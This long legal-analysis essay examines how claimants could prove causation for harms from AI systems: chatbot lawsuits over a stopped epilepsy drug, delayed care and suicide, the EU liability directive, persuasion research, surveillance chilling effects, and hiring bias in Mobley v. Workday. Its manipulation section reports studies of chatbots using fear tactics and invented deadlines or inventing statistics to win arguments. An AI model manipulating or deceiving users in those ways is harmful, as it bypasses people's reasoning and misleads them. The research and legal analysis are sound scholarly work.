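Unlike a robot that runs somebody over, a chatbot can usually injure a user only through something the user does, such as stopping a medicine, delaying a visit to a doctor or attempting suicide. The company can then argue that the user's decision caused the harm.

Most of the other steps look traceable in the lawsuit that Bowen Wan's parents filed against OpenAI in October 2026. They say that ChatGPT helped their daughter reduce her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to zero before she died, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Doctors have long known that stopping such drugs can cause dangerous seizures, so general causation should not be difficult to prove. The chat log would presumably show the schedule for reducing the dose. But her parents must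 still show that she would not have stopped the drug without ChatGPT's help, and OpenAI may argue that she should have asked a doctor.

A Florida pastor suing OpenAI says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He has to prove that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor sooner and that earlier treatment would have prevented the injury.

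American courts have been most reluctant to impose liability for suicide. They traditionally treated it as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation, with exceptions for defendants such as jails and psychiatric hospitals that had a duty to keep the person safe. In 1988 California's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a church whose pastors had counselled a young man before his suicide, because non-therapist counsellors had no legal duty to prevent it. The same year, a Californian appeal court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had led a 19-year-old to kill himself. The court thought Osbourne could not have foreseen such a response to a song recorded years earlier for the general public.

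A chatbot company is in a weaker position than Osbourne because a chatbot composes its reply for one user, who may have just said that he wants to die, while a record is the same for every listener. The claim against the church is a more awkward precedent for the family, because the pastors also knew the person they were talking to. A product liability claim can avoid this problem. A manufacturer already has a duty to make its product reasonably safe for users, so the family does not have to show that the company took on the role of a therapist.

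The family must still address the user's own decision to die. They can argue that suicide was the danger that made the design unsafe. If a chatbot needs safeguards because suicidal people use it, a suicide that follows from a missing safeguard is hardly an unexpected intervening cause. They can also argue that the product had impaired the user's judgement. California's courts have accepted since 1960 that a defendant can be liable for a suicide if its negligence caused a mental condition that left the victim unable to control the impulse. K.G.M. made a milder version of this argument when she said that the platforms had made her use compulsive, which answers the objection that she could have put down her phone.

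The Volokh Conspiracy reported that four of the coordinated cases against OpenAI also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. This law helps the families because breaking it always involves another person's decision to die, so a defendant who broke it can hardly use that decision as an excuse. But the families would have to show that OpenAI acted deliberately, and it is unclear how a court would decide that a company intended this when its software produced the words.

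These arguments are weaker when someone else made the decision. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be less convincing if the gunman had described his plans in the chat, so here too the case may depend on the chat log.

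### How Europe's new directive helps with proof

Article 9 of the new Product Liability Directive would give a European family suing over a chatbot some help that the Americans lack. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The family may already have the chat log, but it could ask for the company's safety tests or its records of flagged messages. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence, which could include the user's medical records.

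The presumptions in Article 10 can lighten the claimant's burden of proof. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The second presumption may not help much with chatbots, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems and has few mandatory safety rules to break.

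If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question", the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. A broken leg is typical of the harm caused by a robot that fails to detect pedestrians. Whether depression is typical of the harm caused by an over-agreeable chatbot depends on the same population studies that an American court would want for general causation. If experts disagree about those studies, the presumption may never apply.

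Article 10 has a broader presumption for hard cases. If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that they are likely. The court must then presume them. Under the directive's recitals, she does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proving her claim is excessively difficult.

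Letting claimants prove that causation is likely, rather than prove it outright, helps more in some countries than in others. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the difference there may be small. German judges normally have to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt. A 67% probability of causation would ordinarily fall short of that standard but might be enough to show that causation was likely.

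The presumption also covers more of the causal chain than the one in the abandoned AI Liability Directive, which stopped at the system's output. The new presumption extends to the damage, and so in principle to the user's decision to follow the chatbot's advice. The company can rebut it, for instance with messages showing that the user had already decided what to do before she opened the app. Article 13 also allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party's conduct contributed to the damage. National courts will have to decide whether a sick or frightened person who trusted a chatbot was at fault.

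## Proving manipulation and the chilling of speech

Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot that argues about taxes or immigration, but they can't run such a trial to test whether a chatbot drives people to suicide. The evidence that AI changes people's minds is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people ill. But it is much less useful to a claimant, because it rarely shows whose mind changed or whether the influence was improper.

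### How far chatbots move opinions

Kobi Hackenburg, who works at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the largest experiments with his colleagues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for an average of nine minutes, while it tried to move them towards a position the researchers had chosen. One version of GPT-4o raised average agreement by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, a follow-up found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

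Tailoring the arguments to each participant added less than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It lost this advantage when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, which suggests that the advantage came from fitting more claims into a conversation.

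In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the political statements again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations. A civil case can easily take longer than that to reach trial, so a court may find little of the original change left to examine.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, talking to a persuasive chatbot made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Yet the approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures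 came mainly from people who already did. A claimant therefore cannot assume that an experiment about opinions shows how people voted or spent their money.

The researchers paid all participants, but a real campaign cannot count on voters spending ten minutes with its chatbot. An expert witness would need to know how many people had talked to the chatbot, and for how long, to estimate its total effect.

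### When persuasion becomes manipulation

None of this proves that AI manipulated anyone. Someone who changes her mind because a chatbot told her true and relevant facts has no grounds for complaint.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm of the process, in which someone deliberately bypasses a person's reasoning, from the harm of the outcome, in which the person ends up worse off. Manipulation always involves the first but may not cause the second.

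The study's 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one option. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which the researchers had given a hidden goal. In one version they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as stirring up fear or inventing a deadline. In another they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

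In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it was not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief. The instruction to manipulate did make a difference on some measures in the investment and supplement conversations, so manipulation can have an effect, but a court could not assume that it had.

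Claimants would struggle to prove causation with most persuasion experiments, because the experiments show what would have happened without the conversation, while the but-for test concerns what would have happened without the defect. If the manipulative tactics are the defect, the claimant has to compare the chatbot she used with an honest one that argued for the same thing, which might have persuaded her too.

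False claims are hard to classify. In the contest with the debaters, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. If a company trains a model to win arguments and the model learns to invent statistics, it seems fair to call the result manipulation, even if nobody at the company wanted false statements. But a court that requires a deliberate attempt to deceive might disagree.

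Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that medicine, politics and law define manipulation differently, though most definitions include deception or trickery. Krook is particularly worried about chatbots that worsen a user's state of mind over months, through conversations that each seem insignificant. Such influence may involve no trick that an expert could identify in the transcripts.

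### Half a million converts and no claimant

If a chatbot that favours a new policy raises support for it from 50% to 55% among ten million users, it has added 500,000 supporters. Researchers who tested it on 10,000 people, with another 10,000 as a control group, could estimate the rise to within about 1.4 percentage points. A court could then be confident that the chatbot had changed hundreds of thousands of minds.

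Now one of the 5.5 million supporters sues. The fraction that courts use in drug cases puts the probability that she supports the policy because of the chatbot at 5/55, or about 9%. If the court knows nothing more about any of the supporters, the figure is the same for all 5.5 million, and all of them would lose, including the 500,000 whose claims are true.

Even 9% may be too high, because it treats all of the chatbot's influence as wrongful. If an honest version would have raised support to 54%, the manipulation accounts for only one percentage point of the rise, and the claimant's chance is 1/55, or less than 2%.

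Her chance would be higher if the chatbot had also driven some people away. For her chance to exceed one half, the chatbot would have to convert more than 2.75 million people and drive away more than 2.25 million, which would be very unusual.

The answer can change if the claimant can prove what she thought beforehand. In the contest with the debaters, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. If 15% would have switched without any persuasion, the probability that the AI converted a particular switcher is (48 − 15)/48, or 69%. That probability stays above half as long as fewer than 24% would have switched without persuasion. A rate below 24% seems likely, because one group of human persuaders converted only about 24% of opponents. A chat log could prove the user's earlier opinion if she stated it before the argument began.

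Causation is even easier to prove when the effect is extreme. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 voters the wrong date for an election, and the share who fail to vote rises from 40% to 90%. The probability that the error stopped a particular non-voter from voting is 50/90, or 56%, and evidence that she had voted in every previous election would raise it further. She also has a recognisable loss, because English courts have allowed people to sue over a wrongly refused vote since 1703.

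Most people whom a chatbot persuades have no such loss. They think their new opinion is correct, and many would be insulted by the suggestion that a machine had given it to them. The people most likely to be angry are opponents of the policy whom the chatbot didn't persuade. If the policy went to a referendum that would otherwise have been tied, the 500,000 people the chatbot persuaded would decide the result. That effect would be far easier to prove than the effect on any one voter, but the persuaded voters' ballots would be valid, and each voter on the losing side would share the injury with half the electorate.

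Manipulation that costs money is better suited to a lawsuit. The shopping assistant's customers can at least say what they paid, and the company may have tested countdown clocks by showing them to some customers and not to others. Its records would then contain both rates used in the formula.

### Counting what people did not say

A chilling effect is harder to measure. An employer's server stores the messages that employees sent, but not the ones they decided not to send.

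Jon Penney, a legal scholar, partly got around this in a 2016 study of Wikipedia. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney looked at monthly traffic to 48 articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, chosen from a list of terms the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Monthly views of these articles fell from about 3 million just before the disclosures to about 2.2 million within two months. He found no similar fall in the comparison articles.

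Surveillance is a plausible explanation, but probably not the whole one. The Boston Marathon bombing that April had given people a reason to read about terrorism, and some of that interest would have faded anyway. The study also could not identify anyone who had decided against reading an article. Hardly any of the people who did not read the article on car bombs that summer had been planning to, so the fact that someone did not read it does not show that they were deterred.

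The same thing happens on a smaller scale at work. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees discuss a union online in a normal month, but only 60 do so after the company announces that software will read their messages. The monitoring has silenced 40 people, which is a large effect. But 940 employees are now silent, so the chance that the monitoring silenced any one of them is 40/940, or about 4%.

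As with opinions, causation is much easier to prove with a record of what the person did before. If 40 of the 100 regular posters stopped after the announcement, and ten would have stopped in any month, there is a 75% probability that the announcement caused any one of the 40 to stop. One of them can therefore prove causation, but she has to tell a court, and therefore her employer, that she used to discuss a union and would like to do so again.

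Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek, then both at Cornell University, reported experiments in 2024 in which people who thought an AI system was watching them came up with fewer ideas for a theme park than people who thought a person was watching. In one study, over 30% criticised the AI monitoring, compared with about 7% who criticised human monitoring. These complaints don't fit the usual picture of people frightened into silence, though it is easier to complain to a researcher than to a boss. Coming up with fewer ideas in a brainstorming task is also quite different from giving up political speech.

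### Laird and Clapper

In the United States, a person challenging government surveillance must first show standing, and fear alone is not enough. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued over an Army programme that collected information about civilian protest, much of it from newspapers and public meetings. They argued that the programme's existence discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected the case five to four, holding that a subjective chill is "not an adequate substitute for a claim of specific present objective harm".

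The activists' own lawyer had also hurt their case by admitting that they were not people the Army would frighten. People who are really frightened do not sue the government over a chilling effect, and anyone brave enough to sue is likely to look as if their speech has not been chilled.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made such challenges harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers with contacts abroad challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Some had started flying overseas to talk to their contacts in person. The court, again by five to four, said that they had not shown that interception of their own communications was "certainly impending", and that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative danger. The targets were secret, so they could hardly have shown more when the court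 ruled, just over three months before Snowden's disclosures.

The European Court of Human Rights has been more generous about who can sue. Since *Klass v. Germany* (1978), it has accepted that people may sometimes challenge secret surveillance without proving that anyone spied on them. But when the Russian editor Roman Zakharov won such a case in 2015, the court held that the ruling itself was sufficient redress for any distress and awarded him only his legal costs. Looser rules on standing let people bring claims about chilling effects, but they don't establish how much the harm is worth in damages.

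### Monitoring immigrants' posts

Several American lawsuits since 2025 are testing how far *Laird* and *Clapper* reach. Three unions, representing car workers, communications workers and teachers, filed the most relevant one in New York in October 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions, sets out their allegations in *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025). The unions say that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views the government dislikes, and that officials publicise punishments to intimidate others.

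Suing through a union helps with the problem of brave claimants, because frightened members can stay in the background. The unions also claim injuries of their own. In their amended complaint, published by EFF (2026), they say that members have become less engaged, which has made it harder to recruit and organise, and that they have had to redirect resources to compensate. The redirected resources are probably the weakest of these injuries, because the Supreme Court warned in 2024 that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing", much as it had told the travellers in *Clapper*. A loss of members is harder to dismiss as self-inflicted.

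Law360 reported that the government argued the unions lacked standing, and that the unions answered that injuries to their members' freedom of speech were enough. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case go ahead, according to EFF. At that stage a judge normally assumes that the claimants' factual allegations are true, so the unions still have to prove that the programme works as they describe and that it silenced anyone.

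Similar claimants have had mixed results. Two documentary film organisations challenged the rule that makes visa applicants list their social media accounts, and an appeals court in Washington rejected their case in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) explains that even if the organisations had suffered real injuries, they had not alleged facts showing that winning would remedy those injuries. A film-maker who fears that American officials will read her posts may stay quiet even if the visa form no longer asks for her username.

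Stanford University's student newspaper has done better so far. The paper and two students on visas sued over the government's use of immigration law against people who criticise Israel. The paper said that writers had turned down assignments and asked it to remove old articles. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case in its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*. The case is not mainly about AI, but it suggests that good evidence of silence can come from editors, who know which articles they commissioned and who suddenly declined to write them.

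A claim of chilled speech is also stronger if the government has singled somebody out. The American Civil Liberties Union says government lawyers have issued dozens of subpoenas to identify online critics of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and it has asked a court to block the subpoenas (Buchanan, 2026, *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics*). Someone whose name an investigator has demanded has a much more specific grievance than someone who worries that software may be reading her posts.

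### When the system works as intended

A claimant who proved that speech was chilled would still usually have no product liability claim. The unions are suing the government, which uses the system, and asking the court to declare the programme unlawful and set it aside. To sue the vendor instead, they would have to show that the system is defective, but a monitoring tool that finds every critical post is doing what the customer paid for.

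Fixing real defects in a monitoring tool could reduce the chilling of speech or make it worse. If the tool often mistakes jokes for threats, it frightens people who have done nothing wrong, and a correction by the vendor would help them. But genuine critics might be more afraid of a tool that never makes mistakes. The chilling effect comes from the choice to watch people and punish them for their opinions, and the vendor's engineers may have had no say in that choice.

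American law also makes it very hard to get money from the federal government for this kind of wrong. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers personally for damages for retaliating against their speech. Claimants can still ask a court to stop an unlawful programme, which is probably what most silenced people want, and they can do so without estimating how many posts were never written or what each would have been worth.

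### Would easier rules of proof help?

Proportional liability would make a company pay for the share of the harm it probably caused, so a claimant whose claim had a 9% chance of being right would receive 9% of her loss. If each of the 500,000 converts had lost €22, the company would pay €2 to each of the 5.5 million supporters. The total, €11 million, would equal the harm it had done. Five million people would receive €2 they were not owed, and the real victims would each be €20 short, but the company would have the right incentive if everybody claimed.

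Courts have done something like this before. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved women who said they had developed tumours because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), Britain's highest court made employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos liable in proportion to the risk each had created. Within months, Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue, because it left victims without full compensation when some of their employers no longer existed.

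In both cases the claimants had a serious disease and did not know whom to blame. With political manipulation, the company is known but the loss is not, and awarding 9% of the loss does not help when the total is unknown. The countdown clocks are a better candidate. If 12% of customers buy a kettle when they see a clock and 10% buy it when they don't, each buyer could recover a sixth of what an unwanted kettle cost her. The buyers would still need a collective action, since the sum is too small for any of them to sue alone.

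Proportional liability works worst for chilling effects. The employer in the union example would owe each of its 940 silent employees 4% of the value of a conversation, although most of them would have stayed silent anyway. The court would also need to know how many people talked about the union before the monitoring began, which is possible only if someone was counting them at the time.

Another option is to presume harm once the claimant has proved that the defendant did something wrong. Libel law has traditionally done this for some false statements, and the German ruling that loss of control over data is itself damage comes close. For manipulation, this would mean compensating what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm. The customer would only have to show that the assistant used a fake clock on her, even if she would have bought the kettle anyway. This is workable for a short list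 of specific tricks, but much less so for a chatbot that selects true facts a little unfairly, because a court would still have to decide whether that is wrong.

Presumed harm suits chilling effects better than proportional liability does. An employee could recover for unlawful monitoring without revealing what she had wanted to say, and the court would not have to guess who had kept quiet. But the presumption requires a legal wrong, so it would not help employees who are monitored lawfully. *TransUnion* would also limit its use in American federal courts.

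Lawmakers could also require companies to keep exposure logs, which record what a system showed to whom and which version was running. Logs would help the voters who received the wrong election date and the shoppers who saw a fake clock, because many of them would otherwise never know they had been misled. Logs could also show that a campaign had aimed a chatbot at people likely to change their minds. But if a supporter of the policy never said what she thought beforehand, logs would not raise the probability that the chatbot changed her mind from 9% to 51%.

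A log of political conversations can also be used for surveillance. If users knew that a company had to keep everything they said to a chatbot about abortion or immigration in case somebody sued, some would stop asking about those subjects. The company could reduce the danger by storing the chatbot's messages and the model version and deleting most of what users wrote, but that would destroy the evidence of what they believed before the conversation.

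For monitoring, agencies should have to log each time their software or an official examines someone's account, and to tell that person later. She could then prove that she had been monitored, which the claimants in *Clapper* could not. Agencies will object that this would tip off genuine suspects, which is a good reason to delay the notice but a poor reason not to keep the log.

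## Proving discrimination that builds up over many decisions

A hiring tool's records can show the pass rates for older and younger applicants. A court can use the younger group's rate to estimate how the older group would have done under a fair tool. This comparison makes discrimination easier to prove than manipulation or a chilling effect. American courts have weighed such statistics since the 1970s.

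### Disparate impact in three steps

American law forbids intentional discrimination, such as throwing away older people's job applications. It also forbids disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina company, reserved its better jobs for people who had a high-school diploma and could pass two general tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The company could not show that the diploma or the tests had much to do with the work. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, in 1991.

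The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a significant disparity. Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of such a disparity if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a smaller disparity but that the employer refuses to adopt.

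The search for a less discriminatory alternative resembles the search for a reasonable alternative design in product liability. It suits software well because, as Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. They want companies to have a duty to look for the less discriminatory ones. Without that duty, a claimant would need access to the model and its data to look for one herself.

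The law gives older applicants less help. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, but an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that the employer does not also have to look for a fairer alternative. An employer whose tool marked applicants down for having trained long ago might therefore win, even if a skills test would have worked just as well.

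Group statistics can prove that a practice was unlawful without showing whom it harmed. After a fire department test in 1995, Chicago hired only from applicants who scored at least 89, which excluded a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones. The city could not justify the cut-off. About 6,000 Black applicants had passed with lower scores, and nobody could say which of them would have become firefighters under a fair rule. The city eventually had to hire 111 of them and pay damages to the rest. This remedy is close to proportional liability, and it was workable because a court could estimate how many jobs the group had lost and what a firefighter earned.

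### The burden of proof in Europe

The European equivalent is indirect discrimination, and claimants need less evidence at the outset. They have to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none. To justify a practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A practice is not necessary if a fairer one would achieve the same aim, so the employer has to rule out fairer alternatives, whereas American law leaves it to the claimant to show that one exists.

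Courts can also shift the burden of proof to a secretive employer. Women at the Danish company Danfoss earned about 7% less than men on average, and employees could not see how their pay was set. In 1989, the Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the pay system was fair. The same reasoning could apply to an employer who cannot explain its hiring tool's scores, but someone would first have to find a gap between groups. Danfoss employees had a union that could compare their pay, but rejected applicants do not know each other.

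A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer, without an interview. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked whom the company had hired. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that she had no right to know, although a company's refusal to disclose any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim the following year.

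Europeans who prove discrimination in hiring can sometimes win compensation without showing that they would have got the job. In 1997 the Court of Justice accepted that Germany could limit compensation to three months' salary for applicants who would have been rejected anyway. The employer has to prove that they would have been, because it holds all the applications. Even the limited award can be far larger than the €100 a German court suggested for lost control over data.

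### A small gap and a million applicants

Suppose a tool gives interviews to 10% of applicants from group A and 8% of equally qualified applicants from group B. A gap of this size is realistic. Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models score about 361,000 CVs, varying the candidates' apparent race and sex at random. The models tended to score women higher and Black men lower, enough to change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

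Group B's rate is exactly four-fifths of group A's, so the tool just meets the American rule of thumb. Smaller disparities can still count if they are statistically significant, but an employer with 200 applicants from each group would see 20 interviews against 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A two-point gap would need about 1,600 applicants from each group to pass the usual significance test. A single employer may not get that many in a year, even if the vendor's system handles that many every hour, as it may.

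The formula that courts use for illnesses gives a 2.2% chance that a rejected applicant from group B would have got an interview without the gap (the gap of 0.02 divided by the group's rejection rate of 0.92). But if a million people from group B apply, the gap means 20,000 fewer interviews for the group.

The odds change when she applies for many jobs. If 20 employers make independent decisions at these rates, 88% of group A will get at least one interview, compared with 81% of group B. Among the people in group B who get none, about 36% would have had at least one at group A's rate. After 32 rejections and no interviews, that figure passes 50%. She could then show that the gap had more likely than not deprived her of at least one interview, but not which one. Each employer could still argue that there was only a 2.2% chance that she would have got its interview at group A's rate. The combined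 figure would help her only against a defendant responsible for all of the rejections, such as a vendor that had supplied every employer.

### When every employer uses the same tool

However, the decisions might not be independent if one vendor supplied every employer. If all 20 employers use the same tool and it always gives a person the same answer, only 10% of group A and 8% of group B get any interviews, and each of those people gets 20. A court would then learn nothing more from repeated rejections than from the first, and the chance that the gap had harmed a particular applicant would go back to 2.2%.

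The total number of interviews does not change, but far more people get none. The gap between the groups in the share of people who get any interview narrows from nearly seven percentage points to two, so the shared tool would look fairer on that measure. Discrimination law compares groups, so it offers little help to the 90% of group A who also get no interviews.

Real employers want different skills and configure their software differently, so actual cases probably fall between these extremes. In a 2021 theoretical paper on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too. In their model, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either of two firms' recruiters, the firms may hire better people overall if both rely on recruiters. The second recruiter can spot someone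 the first one missed, while a shared algorithm makes the same mistakes at both firms.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied how sharing affects the people being judged. They divided the rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the 20-employer example, the ratio for group A is about seven, because 90% get no interviews, compared with an expected 12%. When the researchers trained models on census data, sharing the training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how it was adapted.

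Audits of commercial systems have found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested systems that classify text, images and speech, and found that some people were misclassified by every system on the market. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom a competitor already classified correctly. Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. None of these studies measured how many job-seekers a shared tool has shut out, which would require records from many employers.

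### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of vendor liability is a case against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none. One was almost the same as the job he was already doing as a contractor for the same employer. Another rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday but not the employers.

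Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, and that federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find people for jobs. But the law also covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers had handed Workday part of the work of rejecting applicants. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in the decision.

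Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without the agency theory nobody would be liable. This is a strong argument for holding vendors liable, because they may be the only ones who know how their tools work. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

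She let the disparate impact claims continue, comparing his record to a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing at one employer. That was enough to start a case, but it would be weak evidence at trial. The plaintiffs say people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had this average chance, only about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. Mobley's run of rejections therefore suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause was a biased tool or something employers would have noticed for themselves.

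In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Derek Mobley invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020, if its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend them. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. That figure included applicants of every age and employers who had switched the AI off. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold the notice.

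Lin also defined the injury in a way that avoids the 2.2% problem, at least for applicants who want the court to stop the practice. They were harmed if they had to compete on unequal terms, whether or not they would have got the job. They must also intend to apply through Workday again. Their qualifications could still matter if they ask for money, and Lin suggested that the court decide damages person by person at a later stage.

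Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a notice carried by KCCR. More than 15,000 did. Even if only ten million people were eligible, only about one in 670 joined.

The day before the deadline, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held otherwise. Workday argued that an earlier Californian ruling in applicants' favour depended on deference to federal agencies, which the Supreme Court had since curtailed, but Lin rejected this argument (HR Dive, 2026). Workday renewed it on 27 March when it asked for an immediate appeal (Chang, 2026). Lin refused in July because an appeal at that stage would not move the case forward. If a higher court later sides with Workday, the whole age collective could fail, although the claims about race, sex and disability would survive.

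In June the plaintiffs won one important ruling and lost another. Lin let them use California's discrimination law because they say Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The ruling could help applicants who live outside California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under state law Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, even if its customers are not. Lin also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the tools penalise signs of past illness, such as medical leave. But the court held that attorney-client privilege protects the results of Workday's own bias tests, so the plaintiffs will not see them, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company that tests its tools through its lawyers may therefore be able to withhold the best evidence of a disparity.

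On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says most people who joined the collective have no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the three features in dispute came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only if an employer turns them on. If Lin accepts this, she may find that the plaintiffs have no single practice to challenge.

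Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This undermines the idea that a rejection is a sign of biased software. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether the software is biased, because employers reject most applicants with or without the feature, and applicants' accounts couldn't show the difference between a 90% rejection rate and, say, a 92% one.

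The missing statistics are a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. Workday says that the data they obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the court has still not decided whether older applicants do worse. It will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

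### What the 2025 executive order changed

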